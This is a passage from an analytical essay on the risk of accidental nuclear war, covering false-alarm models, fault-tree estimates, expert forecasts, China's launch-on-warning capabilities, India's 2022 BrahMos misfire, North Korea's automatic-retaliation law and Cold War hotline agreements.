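Some pairs can be excluded because neither state has the sensors to launch on a false reading. Suppose again that only the United States, Russia and China could do so. The other six states form 15 pairs among themselves, and excluding those leaves 21. The United States would probably not suspect Britain, France or Israel of attacking it, so excluding those three pairs leaves 18. India and Pakistan have deployed no missiles that can reach the United States, so excluding their two pairs with it leaves 16.

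Leaving out countries on good terms would shorten the list further, but relations can change. China and the Soviet Union were allies in the 1950s and fought on their border in 1969. The first step also removes India and Pakistan, which have had several crises since 1998, but only because the count leaves out false reports of an attack that don't come from warning sensors.

The risks in the remaining pairs are not independent either. A computer fault that showed nonexistent missiles on American warning screens would affect every pair that includes the United States. A crisis over Taiwan could raise tensions in several pairs at once.

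### Three errors that grow at different speeds

A false alarm can occur with only one state involved. The rising Moon would have set off a false missile warning at the Thule radar however many countries had nuclear weapons. The number of false alarms therefore depends on how many states watch for missiles, and a new arsenal adds none if its owner has no warning sensors.

Misreading a launch's target involves a launcher and an observer, so *n* states give *n*(*n* − 1) possible cases, twice the number of pairs. Misattributing a real launch also involves a third state that gets the blame, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) possible cases. The next table shows these maximums, which assume that every state has sensors and could plausibly be a suspect.

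| Nuclear states | States that could have a false alarm | Ways to misread a target | Ways to blame the wrong state for a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 9 | 9 | 72 | 504 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 720 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 1,320 |

A tenth state would raise the three counts by 11, 25 and 43 per cent. The concern about adding arsenals is therefore strongest for misattribution, but that error also has the fewest known examples. Nearly all the serious alarms on record were false alarms, which grow most slowly with the number of arsenals.

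### Whether a new arsenal makes other wars less likely

These counts do not measure the effect of deterrence. If Waltz is right that nuclear weapons make governments more careful, a new arsenal could lower the risk for existing nuclear states.

Intriligator and Brito (1981), in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, separated calculated war, which a government starts on purpose, from accidental war. Another arsenal may discourage calculated war while creating more opportunities for accidental war. Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, then showed that even the total risk of calculated war can rise or fall when each state becomes more cautious, depending on how much each state's behaviour changes.

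Suppose each of nine states has the same small chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year, and a tenth state joins them. The total risk falls only if the chance for each state drops by more than 10 per cent. If it drops by 5 per cent, the total rises by about 6 per cent, and if it drops by 15 per cent, the total falls by about 6 per cent. The same argument works for any number of states, but because it uses no data, it cannot produce an estimate of the risk.

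A new arsenal could make accidental war less likely only indirectly, by preventing crises in which leaders might believe a false alarm.

### From a crisis to an alarm nobody can resolve

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight estimate the chance of a disaster that has not yet happened by breaking it into steps, some of which have occurred. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman thinks the method is promising for nuclear deterrence but says an in-depth assessment would require much more research.

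*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes Hellman's 2008 model, which has four steps. Events that could lead to a crisis between Washington and Moscow happen about 0.06 times a year, and a third of them grow into something like the Cuban missile crisis. Such a crisis has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that use has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the steps gives a 0.02 to 0.5 per cent chance of full-scale war each year.

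The first two numbers are based on three historical events in about 50 years. Baum and colleagues point out that with slightly different luck there might have been one such event or five. The last two numbers are guesses, and they account for all of the 25-fold range in the result.

Hellman's model does not include false alarms. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the effects false alarms might have once a superpower crisis had begun. They assumed that both sides would adopt launch on warning, and they used alarm rates from NORAD. They concluded that an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

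The danger in this kind of model is an alarm that officers cannot explain before time runs out. If the time they need follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *y* minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*). *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses this formula in a later model, with a most likely value of 3.5 minutes for *y* and decision times that draw on Wallace and colleagues. The table applies the formula to launch on warning.

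| What the alarm looks like | Most likely decision time | Chance the alarm is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM attack on the United States | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
| ICBM attack on Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine attack on the United States | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| Submarine attack on Russia | Almost none | Almost 100% |

NORAD recorded between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year from 1977 to 1983. At 149 a year, the midpoint of that range, a 30-day crisis would include about 12. If they all looked like ICBM attacks on the United States, the chance that at least one lasted longer than the decision time would be about 4 per cent. If they all looked like submarine attacks, at least one would almost certainly last longer than the decision time. The result therefore depends far more on how close the submarines are than on the number of false alarms.

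The estimate by Wallace and colleagues covers two states and assumes a crisis is already under way. It gives the chance of a dangerous alarm but not the chance that a leader would then fire. If such crises happen once every 50 years, a 50 per cent chance of a dangerous alarm in each one means about one such alarm a century.

### A fault tree for the United States and Russia

Barrett and colleagues tried to model the whole path from alarm to inadvertent war, in which one side launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could produce a failure. It has four branches, because an alarm may come in a calm period or a crisis, and its cause may be an ordinary fault or a nuclear terrorist attack that resembles a strike by the other side. For each branch, they multiply the rate of alarms by the chance that an alarm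 reaches the national leader and by the chance that the leader then fires. They then add the results.

Many of these inputs are uncertain, so the researchers gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The median result was a 0.9 per cent chance of a mistaken launch each year, and the mean was 2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent a year, which over 50 years amounts to a chance of between 1 and 97 per cent.

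About half of the mean risk came from calm periods. When the researchers assumed that no leader would believe an alarm outside a crisis, the mean fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. Podvig is most reassuring about Russia on this point, so the lower figures fit better if his account is right.

The weakest input is the chance that a leader would fire. In the *Appendix and Supplement* to their paper, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) base the figure for calm periods on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. They first treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the cases in which a leader held back. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). One case therefore gives a one in three chance that a leader would launch on the next alarm to reach them. They found no cases for crisis periods, so the average there is one in two.

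Podvig doubts that the 1995 alarm led anyone to activate the Russian leaders' terminals. If he is right and the case does not count, this method's estimate for calm periods oddly rises from a third to a half, because the model loses its only example of restraint. The one-in-three figure reflects ignorance, and few people who have studied Russian or American leaders would offer it as a forecast.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies, since an error in a shared input affects both sides of a comparison. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. The researchers also tested a milder version of Podvig's plan for secretly keeping forces off alert most of the time, in which forces would be off alert half of the time. The median would fall to 0.5 per cent if both countries did this and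 to 0.7 per cent if only one did.

The only third parties in this model are terrorists, and they add little risk. Ordinary faults produced the most serious level of alarm at a median rate of about once a century, and terrorist attacks did so at about a seventeenth of that rate. The model does not include other countries' missiles. Three years later, Barrett noted in his RAND paper that the spread of ballistic missiles around the world could produce convincing signals on satellites and radars at the same time. More arsenals could therefore raise the risk even between Washington and Moscow, but he did not estimate by how much.

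### Estimates that cover every nuclear state

Baum and colleagues extended the fault tree to all nuclear states and identified 14 routes to nuclear war. Six begin with a crisis or a conventional war that escalates, on purpose or not. Four begin with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb. The last four are false alarms, caused by a military exercise, a harmless civilian event, human error or a technical fault.

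They also collected 60 historical incidents and matched them to the routes, but deliberately gave no probabilities. Turning incidents into probabilities requires judging how close each one came to war, and historians disagree about that. Some think many of the incidents came very close, while at least one historian argues that none has since 1945. The number of nuclear states is not a variable in the model, so it would need separate figures for each state before anyone could use it to test the effect of a tenth arsenal.

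In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren used Bayes' rule to estimate the risk of nuclear war the world had faced over 66 years from three routes (a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war). He put the expected probability of a nuclear war in that period above 50 per cent, which corresponds to a constant risk of a little over 1 per cent a year. Accidents account for only part of that total.

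Forecasters have given lower estimates. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. They asked each person for the probability that, by 2030, a state would detonate a nuclear weapon because it wrongly believed it was under attack. The median expert said 1.3 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.1 per cent.

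The next table converts the main estimates into rough yearly chances. They measure different events, so they are only loosely comparable.

| Estimate | States covered | Event | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman's 2008 model, from Baum and colleagues | United States and Russia | Full-scale war growing out of a crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | United States and Russia | Launch on a mistaken warning | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
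| Lundgren | All | Nuclear war by any of three routes | Over 1% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | All | Detonation after a mistaken belief in an attack | 0.2% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | All | The same | 0.02% |

The median expert's estimate for the whole world is less than a quarter of the fault tree's median for two countries. It is also far below the 3.5 per cent a year calculated for 36 independent pairs at 0.1 per cent each. That gap is a good reason not to read the 83 per cent in the first table as a forecast.

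The experts may be wrong, and they disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.1 to 10 per cent. In an earlier survey, from 2005, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred. That does not refute the forecast, and there have been too few nuclear wars to test the accuracy of any survey of this kind.

Williams and colleagues also asked how new nuclear states would change the risk of a catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths by 2045, from any cause. The median expert put that risk at 5 per cent. If Iran acquired nuclear weapons by 2030, the median expert would multiply the risk by 1.5 and the median superforecaster by 1.2. For any other new nuclear state, the multipliers were 1.3 and 1.2. At least a quarter of the experts would not have raised their estimate for a new state other than Iran.

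It is probably a coincidence that those multipliers are close to the 25 per cent increase in pairs that a tenth state would bring. The respondents were considering deliberate war as well as accidents, and they were estimating how the news would change their forecast rather than how much risk the new weapons would cause. Someone who learns that Iran has built a bomb also learns that diplomacy has failed, and may raise their forecast for that reason too.

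The survey gives some support to the idea that several pairs of rivals contribute to the risk. Respondents thought a catastrophe was most likely to begin between Russia and NATO, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across five rivalries, including those between India and Pakistan and on the Korean Peninsula. In one of the five, between Israel and Iran, only Israel has nuclear weapons so far.

Forecasters who look at one rivalry at a time do not agree any better. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 specialists and forecasters estimated how far hypothetical crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China would escalate. Their estimates differed enormously, partly because they disagreed about how escalation works. The Carnegie Endowment also notes that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated a Londoner's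 chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

### What the mathematics settles

Let *R* be the yearly risk of accidental war among the existing nuclear states, *a* the yearly risk that a new arsenal adds through the pairs it forms with existing ones, and *d* the fraction by which it reduces the existing risk, for instance by preventing crises. The total risk rises if *a* is greater than *dR*. If the new arsenal leaves the existing risk unchanged, *d* is zero and any added risk raises the total. *d* could also be negative, if the new state's missile tests and crises made false alarms between other states harder to dismiss.

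Waltz's argument gives little reason to expect a large *d*, because it is mostly about wars between the new nuclear state and its neighbours. The mathematics therefore supports the view that more arsenals mean more accidental risk, other things being equal, but it cannot show that the increase is big enough to matter.

The size of the risk per pair can't be settled from history either. Today's nine nuclear states have accumulated about 1,500 pair-years, one for each year that each pair has existed, counting from each state's first nuclear test, but from 1967 for Israel and 1998 for India. If every pair had run an independent 0.1 per cent risk every year, the chance of reaching 2026 without an accidental war would have been about 23 per cent, so avoiding one would have been lucky but not remarkable. The record is strong evidence only against an average risk above about 0.2 per cent per pair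 each year. It is compatible with any lower risk, including almost zero.

Whether preventing a new arsenal would reduce the risk more than taking forces off alert depends on the yearly risk assumed for each dangerous pair of states. Suppose a tenth nuclear state without sensors adds three such pairs, one each with the United States, Russia and China. At 0.1 per cent per pair, it adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk. That is more than the 0.2 points by which the fault tree's median would fall if either Washington or Moscow took its forces off alert half of the time. At 0.01 per cent per pair, it would take six or seven such states to cancel out that reduction.

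## How the newer arsenals are built and run

For most of its nuclear history, China ran its arsenal much as Waltz thought a small nuclear state should. It had few warheads, stored them apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed. In 2019 it had about 290 warheads, most of them for missiles that could not reach the continental United States. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) reports that it now has about 620 and has built some 320 ICBM silos since 2020. If China is also moving to launch on warning, the optimists are losing their best example.

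### Why China outgrew its small force

Zhang attributes the growth of China's nuclear arsenal to a change of main adversary. Chinese leaders built their force of the 1980s to hit Soviet cities, and they stopped adding to it once it could do that. After 2011 they came to see the United States as their main adversary. They feared that American weapons could destroy much of a small arsenal on the ground and that missile defences could stop some of what was left. They decided the size of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016.

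On this account, China still wants a reliable ability to retaliate, as it did in the 1980s. That fits Waltz's view of the purpose of nuclear weapons, but not his expectation that a few would be enough. Some American officials suspect a larger aim, such as matching the US arsenal. Cheng (2025) considers that unlikely in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a study from an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

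The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although the stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 as production slowed, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). To reach that total from 620 at the start of 2026, China would have to add 75 to 95 warheads a year, faster than its average of about 47 since 2019. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put the July total at about 600. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, objects that the Pentagon has a bad record of judging the growth of China's arsenal.

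### How close China is to launching on warning

Chinese military writers call launch on warning "early warning counterstrike". California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* quotes the Pentagon's 2025 report as saying that China "probably made progress" towards this ability in 2024. In December 2024 Chinese crews fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as such a counterstrike would require. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, cites the same report as saying that China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles.

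The network has fewer sensors than America's. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) gives estimates of three to five warning satellites and at least seven large radars at six sites, with a reported range of about 4,000 km. With so few satellites, losing one could blind the whole network.

An ICBM that flies 10,000 km in 30 minutes averages 5.6 km per second over the ground, so it would come within that range of a radar near its target about 12 minutes before impact. If Chinese missiles need the same seven minutes to get clear as American ones in the 1975 RAND estimate, leaders who waited for radar confirmation would have about five minutes to decide. By the formula Barrett and colleagues use, an alarm has roughly a one in four chance of remaining unresolved after five minutes. Leaders would have more time if the radars were far forward of the silos, and less if the missile came from a nearby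 submarine.

Crews have been training for speed. In one exercise Gorgoń describes, a brigade fired its missile and dispersed its equipment a minute before the simulated enemy warheads arrived. A retired strategist from the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, claimed that units now react in minutes rather than hours or days.

Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has the sensors, alerted forces and command system for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture, but does not appear to have adopted one yet.

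The best reason to agree with them is Kristensen's (2026) estimate that China keeps most of its warheads in storage. He estimates that only about 34 might have been on missiles in January 2026, including some on submarines, though that figure has considerable uncertainty. If the estimate is right, at least two-thirds of the hundred or more loaded silos hold missiles without nuclear warheads, which could not be used for a nuclear launch on warning. Matt Korda, who has tracked the silo fields in satellite images, told WLRN (2026) that he had been unable to confirm any warheads there.

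But China has a strong reason to go further. In a model from *Is the Hunt Back On?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, no more than two or three Chinese ICBMs would survive an American first strike, even if every new silo held an armed missile. The silos therefore add little to China's ability to retaliate unless their missiles launch before the attack lands, so *M*, the loss from failing to launch in time, is large for China. China also keeps a missile submarine at sea, but CSIS doubts that it would survive either.

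The model describes a strike from the attacker's side, and the attacker would have to trust it completely. Two or three surviving missiles could still destroy two or three American cities, which Waltz would consider ample for deterrence. Chinese leaders evidently do not want to depend on so few surviving missiles.

### A promise that a false alarm could break

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in a November 2025 policy paper. The paper also says China is improving its early warning and rapid response. The Arms Control Association notes that this statement falls short of confirming the Pentagon's claim.

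Chinese officials have disagreed about whether launch on warning is compatible with China's no-first-use promise. A 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Science allows a launch once China has confirmed that an enemy has fired nuclear missiles, and treats this as retaliation. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said in 2019 that launch on warning would violate no first use, and he called on every nuclear state to give it up. The textbook's argument fails if the warning is false, because China would then have used nuclear weapons first while believing it had kept its promise.

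Cheng finds little evidence that China is abandoning its no-first-use policy. China's missile exercises assume that an enemy has already struck with nuclear weapons, and they include operations under radioactive contamination. She expects leaders to reconsider the policy only if the regime's survival were at stake. The risk of accidental war, though, depends more on what evidence they would accept that another country had used nuclear weapons first.

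### Whether China would catch a false alarm

China now has both kinds of sensor needed for two-sensor confirmation, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably has no rule requiring it. Chinese researchers are trying to combine data from many sensors into a single assessment, often with machine learning, because this is faster and can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor.

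Such a verdict can hide a conflict between sensors. In an invented example, satellites report a launch with a signal 100,000 times more likely in a real attack than without one, while radars detect nothing, which is 20 times more likely if there is no attack. Combined, the evidence favours an attack by 5,000 to one. In a crisis, with a prior chance of one in a hundred, a program would report a 98 per cent probability of attack. A two-sensor rule would have stopped the process because the radars detected nothing. If a satellite fault had produced the signal, the 100,000 figure would be wrong, and so would the combined result.

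Richter and Tom cite other signs that China puts speed first. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence found that their authors worried mainly about missing a real attack, an emphasis American military analysts did not share. More recently, a Rocket Force research director won praise for removing security steps that slowed command.

Chinese experts know about past false alarms. A writer in the armed forces' newspaper cited those of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and engineers at China's air force early-warning academy have published studies of what causes false alarms in infrared satellites. In 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should control nuclear decisions. All this evidence comes from open publications, and a government could keep its rules for confirming a warning secret. Richter and Tom admit they cannot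 judge with high confidence.

The organisation around the sensors is also unsettled. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) records that in April 2024 China dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which, according to Cheng, had run the large warning radars. Xi has also been removing senior commanders, including some in the Rocket Force. Cheng expects Xi's distrust to lead him to keep launch authority to himself, which would reduce the danger of an officer firing without orders. But officers who have seen their superiors removed have good reason to hide mistakes, and Sagan's theory predicts that such an organisation will learn slowly.

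### Warheads in storage in South Asia

Analysts have long believed that India and Pakistan store most of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. A false alarm cannot cause a nuclear launch within minutes if crews must first fetch and attach the warhead. Storing the warheads separately probably does more to prevent an accidental war between the two countries than any sensor could.

New weapons in India and Pakistan are eroding the practice of storing warheads apart from missiles. Some of India's newer missiles travel in sealed canisters, which suit missiles with warheads already attached, and a submarine on a deterrent patrol has to carry its warheads. Pakistan has developed the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 70 km, to stop an invading army. It would have to be near the front, so commanders there might need warheads early in a war. These weapons make early assembly more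 attractive, but they do not prove that either country keeps land-based missiles armed in peacetime.

India and Pakistan would have almost no time to check a missile warning. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 680 km apart, and a ballistic missile on the most efficient path would cover that distance in about six minutes. Sagan counted such short flight times among the dangers facing new nuclear states. They matter less for a force that cannot fire within six minutes, because its government has to wait whatever its radars show. The danger would grow if both countries kept armed missiles ready and began to think they could fire before an incoming missile landed.

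### The missile that India fired by accident

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian Air Force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, and nobody was hurt.

A road convoy was about to move loaded missile launchers as part of an inspection. The air force later told the Delhi High Court that the missile's "combat connectors" had remained attached to a junction box, and that this led to the launch. Samaa TV's *IAF admits this failure behind accidental BrahMos missile firing into Pakistan* reports the air force's finding that the convoy commander failed to make sure crews disconnected every missile before the convoy set off.

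Pakistan's military announced that its air defence centre detected the object at 6:43 p.m. and that it crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. Pakistan did not shoot it down. The Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies, a Pakistani institute, says the missile flew 141 km inside the country, while The EurAsian Times says 124 km. Pakistan traced the launch to Sirsa, but The EurAsian Times places it near Ambala, nearly 200 km away. Pakistan had therefore identified the right country, even if it was wrong about the base.

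Pakistan protested the next day. India admitted the launch on 11 March, blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies complains that India did not use the two armies' hotline to warn Pakistan and broke a 1991 agreement to report airspace violations promptly. Pakistan did not retaliate. It called for a joint investigation, which India did not accept, and took the matter to the United Nations.

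In August 2022, an Indian court of inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedures in the misfiring of a BrahMos missile that landed in Pakistan, and the air force dismissed them. Kadidal (2022) reported the finding as human error, so the explanation no longer included a malfunction. One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, sued, saying the air force had unfairly blamed him. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that the government's lawyer told the court the launch "could have led to a situation of war".

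Some Pakistani writers do not believe the BrahMos firing was an accident, including Ul Hassan (2024), whose *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* suspects it was deliberate. The detailed account of the connectors and the dismissal of three officers make an accident much more likely, but Pakistan has had to rely on India's account, and a joint investigation would have been more persuasive.

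Optimists can point to Pakistan's restraint. Its officers watched a fast missile from a nuclear-armed enemy for seven minutes without knowing what it carried, and nobody did anything irreversible. A single missile did not look like the start of a war, and Pakistan had no quick nuclear response to consider because its warheads were in storage.

Pessimists can point to nearly everything else. The safety of a dangerous weapon depended on a routine check before a drive, and the check failed. The air force dismissed individual officers, and its public account of the cause changed. Nobody used the hotline when an early call could have helped. This is close to what Sagan predicted. It does not show that newer nuclear states are worse than older ones, since in 1970 an American Athena test rocket missed its range in New Mexico and crashed in the Mexican desert, although Mexico had no nuclear weapons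 and was not an enemy of the United States.

### The same missile in a real conflict

Three years later, Pakistan would have found it much harder to dismiss a stray missile. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April 2025, India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged air, missile and drone strikes until a ceasefire on 10 May. Bunn calls the Indian strikes the deepest in 50 years. Pakistan's weapons included the ground-launched Fateh-2 missile.

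Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, said India had used the BrahMos. One of his advisers, Rana Sanaullah, later said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos heading for Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi, carried a nuclear warhead. Sanaullah had a political interest in making the attack sound reckless. But radar cannot show what kind of warhead a missile carries, and the base is close to the headquarters of the organisation that guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan could have mistaken a conventional strike there for an attempt to disable its arsenal.

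The conflict ended in four days without any sign that either side had prepared to use nuclear weapons. That supports Waltz's revised claim that fear of escalation keeps wars between nuclear states small. It also fits Snyder's paradox, because India struck deeper than it had in earlier crises. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) stresses how quickly the fighting escalated. If each crisis begins at the level where the last one ended, the fact that past crises ended safely is weaker evidence that the next one will.

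### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a preset plan. The law also permits nuclear use when leaders judge that a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on them is near.

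The law is meant to deter the United States and South Korea from trying to paralyse the arsenal by killing Kim. But its trigger is much looser than that of the Soviet Perimeter system, which required confirmed nuclear explosions. A conventional strike that cut communications could endanger the North Korean command system, and a frightened officer might conclude that a power failure during a crisis had endangered it too.

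North Korea has no known warning satellites or long-range warning radars. It has air defence radars, and in 2025 it displayed an aircraft carrying a large radar, but neither would give it early notice of a distant missile launch. The lack of early warning systems protects it from the type of false alarm that NORAD experienced. But officers carrying out the law might have to rely on explosions, rumours and dead telephone lines, like the Iraqi commanders in Sagan's example.

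Nobody outside North Korea knows whether it has any mechanism for launching "automatically". Kim may have given a few trusted officers instructions to open if he dies, or he may have given no instructions and only published a threat. Austin Long, whose work Cheng cites, argues that party leaders who want central control may avoid delegating. The law both protects and weakens central control, since Kim can keep sole authority during his life only by letting someone else act after his death.

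Kim's plans for using the weapons may matter as much. The Atlantic Council's *A five pillar plan to deter strategic attacks* (2025) reports that American intelligence agencies believe North Korea is moving from pure deterrence towards limited nuclear use on the peninsula to end a war quickly. Weapons for that purpose must be ready early in a conflict, when officers are most likely to mistake a conventional raid for an attempt on Kim's life.

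### Small arsenals that have lasted

Britain and France show that a country can keep a small arsenal for decades without depending on quick launch. France closed its last missile silos in 1996 and now relies on submarines and aircraft. Britain has only submarines, and it has said since 1998 that the one on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire. Neither government would lose its deterrent by waiting to see whether a doubtful warning was real. Both countries are rich, and neither has a nuclear-armed enemy on its border, so Pakistan and North Korea could not easily copy them.

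Israel's arsenal is also small and old, but it supports no firm conclusion because the government neither confirms nor denies that it exists. Outsiders cannot tell whether Israel has a clean safety record or has hidden a bad one. Secrecy also causes problems, as in 2013, when Israel launched a missile over the Mediterranean and at first said it knew nothing about it.

Allied arsenals are only partly separate sources of error. Britain hosts an American warning radar and shares American warning data. The alliance therefore adds few independent false alarms, but a fault in that network could mislead London and Washington together. British submarines also carry Trident missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy. If one were launched from the North Atlantic, Russia could not tell from its flight which country had fired it, and in a war it might respond before finding out.

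Bracken counts at least eighteen countries in the world's nuclear command systems. They are the nine nuclear states, five countries that host American bombs (Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and Turkey), and four whose warning, intelligence or missile defences are closely tied to America's (Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan). None of the nine partners can order a nuclear launch, but they add bases and sensors that an enemy might misread or attack.

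### Who might come next

Iran is the only country whose nuclear programme currently raises the prospect of a tenth arsenal. Bunn said in September 2026 that its enrichment plants were not working but that it still had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs. He thinks the American and Israeli attacks have made Iran want a deterrent more, and guesses that the chance of an Iranian bomb within ten years has risen. Perry World House judged in November that military pressure had not yet made Iran give up the programme through negotiation.

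Some other countries are discussing nuclear weapons but have no known weapons programme. Polls in South Korea have repeatedly found majority support for the country having its own nuclear weapons. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that his country should look at options involving nuclear weapons. He was also discussing protection by France's arsenal.

In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states. The French president alone would still decide whether to fire, so the policy creates no new nuclear state. But it could make French forces' actions harder to interpret if they begin operating from allied countries during a crisis.

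### Which predictions have held up

Waltz and Seng were right about the early decades. Unlike the United States and the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan kept small forces and mostly stored their warheads separately. Kahn expected new arsenals to bring indiscipline and nuclear warning shots, but nothing like that has happened. India and Pakistan have also kept every conflict since 1998 limited.

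The optimists were wrong to assume that governments would stay content with a small hidden force. China lost confidence in its own once American weapons improved, and it bought silos and sensors that make sense together only if it wants the option to fire early. China does not settle the earlier test of Waltz's argument, which was whether newer states that could safely wait would still prepare to launch on warning, because Chinese leaders no longer believe that they could safely wait. That suggests the weakness is in Waltz's premise that a small force is easy to hide, since a rival with better satellites and more accurate missiles can make it hard.

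The BrahMos case, the only one with a public record, fits Sagan's predictions about organisations well. His broader claim that newer organisations are more accident-prone remains unproven, because India, unusually, had to explain itself in court, and nobody has comparable records from Pakistan, North Korea or China.

Arceneaux and Feaver expected these states to control their weapons tightly in peacetime and loosen that control in a crisis, and their forecast fits the evidence best overall. North Korea has written a similar arrangement into law, and Pakistan's short-range missiles also suggest this pattern. Nobody has yet seen control handed over in this way, so peacetime safety in these countries is weak evidence of how they would handle a false alarm in a war.

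## What hotlines and launch notices do in a false alarm, and what has been lost

When officers detect a missile they did not expect, someone in the country that fired it usually knows where it is going. That country's government can send a launch notice a day or more ahead so that officers elsewhere expect the missile. Shared sensor data let officers check their own screens against another country's during the flight, and a hotline lets leaders ask each other what is happening. Inspections and exchanges of data about forces, which take place long before any alarm, affect what officers think the other side has and therefore how they interpret an ambiguous signal.

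The difference in timing matters because a president has ten minutes or less to decide, and a hotline call, unlike a launch notice, uses up some of that time.

### From the hotline to launch notices

In the early 1960s Washington and Moscow each proposed a direct link between their leaders, but as part of rival plans for general disarmament that had stalled. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two governments moved the idea into private talks after the Cuban missile crisis and agreed on a hotline in June 1963. It carried written messages, which are slower than speech but less likely to be misunderstood.

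Using the hotline is voluntary, but the Accident Measures Agreement of September 1971 requires each government to tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Each must also report unidentified objects that its missile warning system detects, and signs of interference with that system, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. It must also announce in advance any missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction.

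The duty to report unidentified objects bears most directly on false alarms and is the hardest to carry out. Officers who dismiss an alarm within minutes have nothing dangerous to report. If they cannot dismiss it, their government has to tell the suspected attacker what its sensors have seen, which also reveals what they have missed. A government can accept that if it plans to wait, but has reason to keep quiet if it might launch within minutes.

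In the early strategic arms talks, around 1970, Soviet negotiators sought common action against attacks by third parties. The Americans proposed instead that each side notify the other of unexplained incidents and interference with warning systems, and the 1971 agreement followed that approach. Common action would have directly addressed catalytic war, but so soon after the Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969, it would have looked like an alliance against China.

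In 1971, American officials considered inviting all five nuclear powers of the time to talks on reducing risks. They dropped the idea because they expected China to feel pressured, or to use the meeting to divide the others. The Soviet Union made the offer anyway, and China refused.

The early agreements left many launches unannounced. The 1971 agreement required no notice for a missile that stayed over Soviet territory. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 requires warnings to ships and aircraft, but these need only identify the dangerous area and don't have to mention that the danger is a missile.

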